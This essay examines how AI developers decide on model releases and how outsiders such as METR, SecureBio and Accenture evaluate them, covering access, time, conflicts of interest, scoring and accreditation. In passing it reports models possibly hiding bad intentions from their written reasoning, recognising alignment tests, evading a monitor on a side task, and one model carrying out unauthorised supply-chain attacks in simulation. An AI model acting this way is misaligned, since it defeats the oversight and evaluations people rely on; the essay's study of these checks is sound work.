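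Anthropic openly began to rely more on judgment in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced version 2.2. The old policy tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, fixed sets of safeguards. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy instead calls for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety, while acknowledging that people will disagree about what counts as strong. Senior executives, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can veto major advances in capability. Regular risk reports set out the evidence. The new policy drops cyber operations from the capabilities to check, and the old promise not to release potentially unsafe models now applies only while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's biological thresholds also depend on judgment, as its decision on Mythos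 5.2 showed.

### Judgment or a fixed threshold

One argument for using expert judgment in release decisions is that the tests are limited. Scores on ExploitBench reached 100 per cent, and many thresholds concern harms that no test measures directly. Experts can also consider evidence that nobody planned to collect, such as the two previously unknown flaws that Astra used during its evaluation, which a rule based only on the planned score would have ignored. Even thezvi, who dislikes Anthropic's new policy, has some sympathy for the view that nobody yet knows where all the lines should be.

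Identical scores can also justify different decisions. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that report 94 per cent accuracy for the same diagnostic system. One introduced it in a randomised rollout and records every case in which a doctor overrules it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision to use the system much better. A guard band accounts for part of this difference, because poorer evidence means larger uncertainty and a stricter limit, but it cannot allow for errors that nobody has thought to estimate.

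Critics of relying on judgment object mainly to companies judging themselves. thezvi argues that a company can always convince itself of a safety case if it wants the release enough, and that the old levels were meant to constrain Anthropic, or at least make it admit when it broke its own rules. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. They want thresholds that include margins for uncertainty and are set with people from outside the industry.

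This argument is stronger on accountability than on accuracy. A fixed threshold can be badly wrong, and the company that wrote it can change it, as Anthropic did. But that change is visible, whereas judgments may become more lenient without leaving a record. For example, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's standard for its two Astra decisions changed between September and November.

A developer can use both a score limit and expert judgment. A score above the preregistered limit would block the release or trigger a second test, and experts could hold back a model that passed. To release a model that failed, they would have to publish their reasons and their estimate of the probability that they are wrong. If releasing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than holding back a safe one, overriding a failure should be harder than overriding a pass. This rule would hold back some safe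 models, and as the table shows, it could do so often when their true rates are close to the threshold.

### Scoring past judgments

People can check expert judgment against later events if the experts make specific claims. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is too vague to check, because it is compatible with both a 2 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that Astra was at the Critical level. If OpenAI had given a probability, such as 60 per cent, people could have scored it on 1 September.

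The Brier score would do for this purpose. On that forecast it would have been (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a forecast of 5 per cent would have scored 0.90, and lower is better. The rule rewards honesty. If experts believe that the chance is p but state q, they expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. Srivastava and Sah mention scoring rules with this property as a way to validate expert opinion. But an outcome decided by the same company is a poor check, since OpenAI made both the August and the September assessments. OIML makes a similar point about factories, where showing that an accepted item was faulty takes a separate measurement much more precise than the original inspection.

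For AI models, the separate measurement could be a test with a larger budget, better elicitation or access to real use. Before release, the developer might state the probability that, within six months, an outside team will get a model past the danger threshold, find a jailbreak that works on most requests, or record a rate of misbehaviour above a given level. Each forecast needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

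OpenAI said at release that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that AISI has since found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. The two tests differ, and Astra may have attacked because it inferred that the targets were not real, so the finding does not refute OpenAI's results. But if OpenAI had forecast a 90 per cent chance that outside tests of unauthorised action would favour Astra, this result would have counted heavily against that forecast.

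When serious surprises are rare, it takes many releases to tell whether a company's forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose a company makes 20 release judgments and gives each a 5 per cent chance of a serious surprise. Even if those probabilities were right, it would see two or more surprises 26 per cent of the time. It would see four or more less than 2 per cent of the time, so it would take about four surprises to show overconfidence. The company can learn faster from frequent, smaller forecasts, as OpenAI did when it predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and checked them after release, although skill at those forecasts may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

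Decisions to hold a model back are harder to score because nobody sees what the model would have done in public. But if only releases are scored, a company gets no feedback on whether its caution was correct or the delay was needless. The company could keep the withheld model and retest it when better methods exist. Testing GPT-6.1 Astra with the following year's methods, alongside the models OpenAI did release, would give some idea of whether the release threshold had been set correctly.

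## Who checks the evaluations, and on what terms

OpenAI judged its own tests when it decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Outsiders can check such a judgment by testing the model themselves, examining how the company reached its conclusion, or running the company's tests on models whose properties they already know. Somebody also has to check that the outsiders are competent and impartial.

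### Four kinds of check

For the biological test, a second evaluation would mean another laboratory putting its own questions to the same model. An auditor would review the developer's plan, logs and reasoning to see whether the evidence supports the decision, perhaps without running the model. To calibrate the test, outsiders would supply reference models, keep the answer key, and count the developer's mistakes. In certification, a body with some authority examines the outside laboratory or auditor and vouches for its work.

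| Check | What it can find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Second evaluation | Dangers that the developer missed or overstated | Whether the developer followed its own rules |
| Audit | Unsupported claims, missing runs, broken promises | Whether the tests themselves work |
| Calibration | The error rates of the tests | Whether real models resemble the reference models |
| Certification | Incompetent or compromised evaluators | Whether a particular result is right |

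The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and bringing in expertise the developer lacks. Companies mostly invite second evaluations, though METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, described below, are audits. Few arrangements combine a second evaluation with an audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) observes that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building a system and its results.

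Calibration by outsiders is even rarer. Most of the blind tests with reference models have been research projects, and Anthropic organised several of them itself. On certification, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending in January 2026 that somebody set up an accreditation programme.

### Access and time

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, lists minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies these conditions to its own biology tests. It asks for one version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too poor to support a judgment, SecureBio promises to say so in its public report.

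An evaluator's access determines which questions it can answer. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters switched off, and the model beat every expert score on the written tests. With the filters on, the same tests would have measured a mixture of knowledge and refusal. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge before release and of its biology safeguards only after a limited release had begun. Testing in this order can still influence a wider release, but the first users get the model before any outsider has tested the protections that justify their access.

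Evaluators have lacked time even more than access. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse.

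An evaluator given a fifth of the time can end up with much less than a fifth of the evidence, because setup takes just as long. Suppose an evaluator needs three days to connect its software, try out prompts and fix crashes, and can then complete 100 runs a day. It would complete 100 runs in four days and 1,700 in 20. If the model's true rate of usable plans is 20 per cent, the standard error is 4 points with 100 runs and 1 point with 1,700. With a danger threshold of 20 per cent and no other source of error, the guard band from the previous section would put the highest acceptable score at 13.4 per cent after four days and 18.4 per cent after 20. A developer that allows less time should therefore have to meet a stricter limit, which would give it a reason to allow more.

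Extra days let evaluators investigate odd results as well as do more runs. An evaluator with only one day may never discover that the harness has been discarding the model's reasoning. In advice summarised by AISI, the French institute in the international network suggests that evaluators short of time first work out which results would affect the decision. For a biological gate, that might mean dropping broad knowledge questions and using the four days to test the steps at which novices fail.

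Evaluators accept short windows because they have little choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses may lose access to the next model, which would leave the public with no outside result. SecureBio accepts the short window and publishes its length, which at least lets readers discount the result.

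### Money and other ties

An evaluator has a direct stake in the result if its fee depends on passing the model. AEF-1 prohibits such fees, and SecureBio never accepts funding on those terms. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies pay. But an evaluator paid the same fee whatever the result may still want to be hired again. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

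METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has reported other ties to them. It disclosed in one report that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing. It shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and some people on the project it reported on had close personal relationships with company employees. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

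Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether because the field is so small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met professionally. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave nobody qualified to interpret the transcripts.

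Brundage and colleagues propose rules that other industries use to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between a company and an audit firm, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on a way of paying auditors that depends less on the company under audit. Using several evaluators with different ties would also help, provided they publish where they disagree.

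### Accenture inside Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises them access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and question staff directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

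Following a model for months could solve the problem of time, because the evaluator does not need to learn everything about it in the week before release. The evaluator can also see what a visitor would miss, such as abandoned checkpoints or a test that the company stopped running after a bad result.

The objection is to the choice of Accenture, which has another business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools among companies. According to NPR, neither company's press release acknowledged a possible conflict. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter does not name Accenture, but it would exclude any evaluator that has "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies.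 If promoting Anthropic's tools is significant business for Accenture, the arrangement fails that condition.

Accenture is large enough to depend less on any one client than a small non-profit would, and it can hire more people than METR or SecureBio. Its knowledge of how businesses use AI may also help it design realistic tests. But it earns money when companies adopt Anthropic's models, so it has a stake in the result even if its fee as an evaluator is fixed. It could lose sales as well as goodwill if its findings stopped a release.

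The letter sets four further conditions. Companies should embed several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board unfiltered. The company may redact only temporarily, and only to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators also need protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

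Anthropic agrees that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. It is paying Accenture directly for now, AFP reports, but believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR about taking part with METR's own funds. A second organisation without the commercial tie would largely answer the objection, as long as it sees the same evidence as Accenture.

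### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's audits show in more detail what an outsider can achieve. Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low. The first considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work on the report. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, samples of alignment test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

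METR also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions its conclusion would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, which overseers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to keep them out of its reasoning without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

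No number of extra test runs would have revealed this, because the information was in the training records. The case also shows that a company can give an inaccurate answer without meaning to deceive anyone. Even with private documents, METR relied partly on the company's word. It had planned to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

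METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but disagreed mainly about how much Opus 4's written reasoning can reveal. METR thought that the model might have learned to act on bad aims, or to recognise tests, without writing anything about either. It also thought that Anthropic gave too much weight to its trials with reference models, because the planted behaviours were common and easy to trigger and so told METR little about subtle ones. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had since changed its report.

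The next review concerned a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two major objections. First, the model may have recognised the alignment tests, which also missed some minor misbehaviour found elsewhere. Second, Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, and METR marked its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

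METR says it would have been less confident in that agreement if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence for a reviewer to use, but it doesn't exist on the day of release, so a review written before release from the same documents would have had to be more cautious.

For the March review, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions. METR dropped one objection and downgraded another because of explanations that do not appear in the company's report. Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing, had methodological problems, and that the model probably does worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

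Anthropic's draft changed during the review, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did the same in May for Anthropic's reporting on the risk that its models might automate AI research. Readers can compare each pair of versions to see what Anthropic changed after criticism, which they could not do if only the final text were published. In the May case, METR again objected to the staff survey, and to the neglect of the danger from AI that speeds up research without fully automating it (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). In October, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned the methods of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

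Anthropic has acted on some of METR's feedback. It corrected facts, clarified arguments, disclosed more, and suggested steps to put less pressure on the written reasoning of future models. The evidence has improved more slowly. In October 2025, METR recommended better ways to estimate the upper limit of models' capabilities, and tests of whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. Its two major objections in March 2026 were about the same subjects. More capable models had made both problems harder in the meantime, so the repetition is only weak evidence that Anthropic neglected the advice.

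### How many faults does an auditor miss?

An auditor that agrees with a company time after time may be auditing a careful company, or may be poor at finding faults. Nobody has measured METR's error rate, but two independent reviews of one report would allow a rough estimate. Suppose an internal team finds 12 faults and an outside auditor finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The auditor caught 6 of the team's 12, or half. If it also caught about half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total:

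12 × 10/6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 faults, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones. The method also requires that neither reviewer see the other's list before finishing their own. Anthropic gave METR its internal team's draft near the start of the 2025 review, which surely helped METR but ruled out this comparison. An auditor could use the company's list and still allow the comparison by submitting its own list first.

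METR considered testing Anthropic's automatic misbehaviour monitors on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour by AI agents. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the recorded behaviours did not closely match those the monitors are designed to detect. Hospital laboratories have the same problem with reference samples that do not react like patients' blood. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models with planted faults, or on real incidents that people had identified.

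### When the public cannot see the evidence

Outside reviewers get private information on condition that they protect it. METR sent its 2025 review to Anthropic before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. Both sides understood that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information and would not approve its conclusions. METR accepted this arrangement as reasonable, and Anthropic asked for no changes. But the understanding about conclusions was informal, and a less friendly company might have read the same agreement differently.

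METR also assesses the company's redactions, which helps readers who cannot see the redacted text. It asks whether the stated reasons are true, whether the secrecy is proportionate, and whether the missing text affects any disagreement. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Four were labelled "intellectual property protection", but METR noted that one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

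The same was broadly true of METR's wider study of four companies in February and March 2026. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions about any of the companies. In its June progress report, METR (2026) adds that its deep access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. For the risk of misaligned models, it considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at each release. They would cover models that staff use but the public never sees. But a model finished the week after an assessment would go unexamined until the next one, so release decisions would still need their own check.

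Deeper access later made the evidence harder to publish. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using interviews and internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's admission that some of the findings that most shaped its view of the risk were redacted.

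Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR is worried about. He also stresses that METR was free to reach its own conclusions. His argument is plausible for a recipe that speeds up research, but outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted text fits that description.

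Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgment instead of weighing the evidence themselves. They would need to trust it less if a second reviewer could see the full text and either agree or dissent. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the public gets a summary while the board, and in some cases a regulator, gets everything.

Secrecy about the test itself raises a different problem, because the evaluator is withholding the information. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private, does not give developers the answers to others, and reports only overall scores so that nobody can train a model on particular tasks. It regularly compares results on the private tasks with those on tasks that others have seen. This comparison can reveal contamination only if the private set is big enough. If a model scores 70 per cent on 150 shared tasks and 55 per cent on 50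 equally difficult private ones, the 15-point gap has a standard error of 8 points and could be chance. With 150 private tasks, the standard error would fall to 5.5 points and the gap would be hard to dismiss.

A developer that gets a bad score on hidden tasks cannot check whether the answer key is right. A third party could check the answers to a random sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rate. This would protect the questions about as well as SecureBio's rules do. SecureBio already lets developers remove confidential business information from its reports, but not unfavourable results, and it states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

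### Levels of assurance

An "independent assessment" of a model could mean four days of questions or eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole company. They take still less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any important deception by the company.

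They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 soon for the few most advanced. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally possible. METR's autumn work at Anthropic has much of what AAL-2 requires, whereas its 2025 review depended on statements it could not verify. More access does not automatically bring more assurance to a release decision, because an evaluator may have every document and still be unable to tell whether the computing figures in them are true.

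Under the proposal, each audit would also list the assumptions it depends on, and its findings would expire if one of them failed, for example because the company had changed the model or the software around it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report already listed the assumptions under which its conclusions would apply to later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, a misaligned model might face weaker safeguards there than at Anthropic, and the argument that the risk was low would have less support.

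Many of those who wrote the proposal work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in a larger market for auditing, but they also have the most experience of what companies currently refuse. Fathom, which has pushed for laws to establish independent verification bodies, argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the access a company grants ends up shaping the evaluator's whole method. Two evaluators with different access may therefore use methods so different that their results cannot be compared. Stating the level would at least warn readers of this.

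### Accrediting the evaluators

Testing laboratories in other fields demonstrate their competence through accreditation, usually under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the laboratory and check its impartiality, staff, methods and records. The laboratory must show that each method suits its purpose, state its measurement uncertainty where relevant, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Accreditation covers only the tests it names, so a laboratory accredited to measure mercury in water is not thereby accredited to measure lead in paint.

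An AI evaluator could already meet many of the standard's requirements by documenting its procedures, keeping logs, publishing error bars and taking part in comparisons of the kind described earlier. Traceability would be harder. Where ordinary units are unavailable, the standard allows certified reference materials or agreed methods, but safety evaluation has hardly any of either. An accreditation body would also need assessors who can recognise a sound test of pathogen risk, and they would come from the same few dozen organisations.

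Accreditation under these conditions could exclude careless evaluators before it could guarantee that evaluators were accurate. It might also do harm if companies came to treat the certificate as proof that a result was right. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, so that a cyber security firm could not use its certificate to assess biological risk.

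They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Until such a body exists, evaluators declare for themselves that they meet AEF-1. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra shows that evaluators can be candid under this system, but no one would inspect an evaluator that was less candid.

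### Promises and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR describes these steps as voluntary. Agreeing to work with an evaluator also leaves open how many days the evaluator gets, what it may see and whether it may publish. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern these matters.

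The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but only recommends that they use outside evaluators. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for valid evaluations that others can reproduce. Tech Policy Press notes that the code also specifies when independent assessment is required. A signatory is exempt from independent assessment if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

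The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a company and an evaluator could both claim to comply while disagreeing about whether four days were enough. Kokotajlo wants laws that make outside evaluations compulsory and specify how extensive they must be. Specifying their extent would do more for an evaluator like SecureBio, which had already been invited to test Astra and lacked only the time to do it properly.
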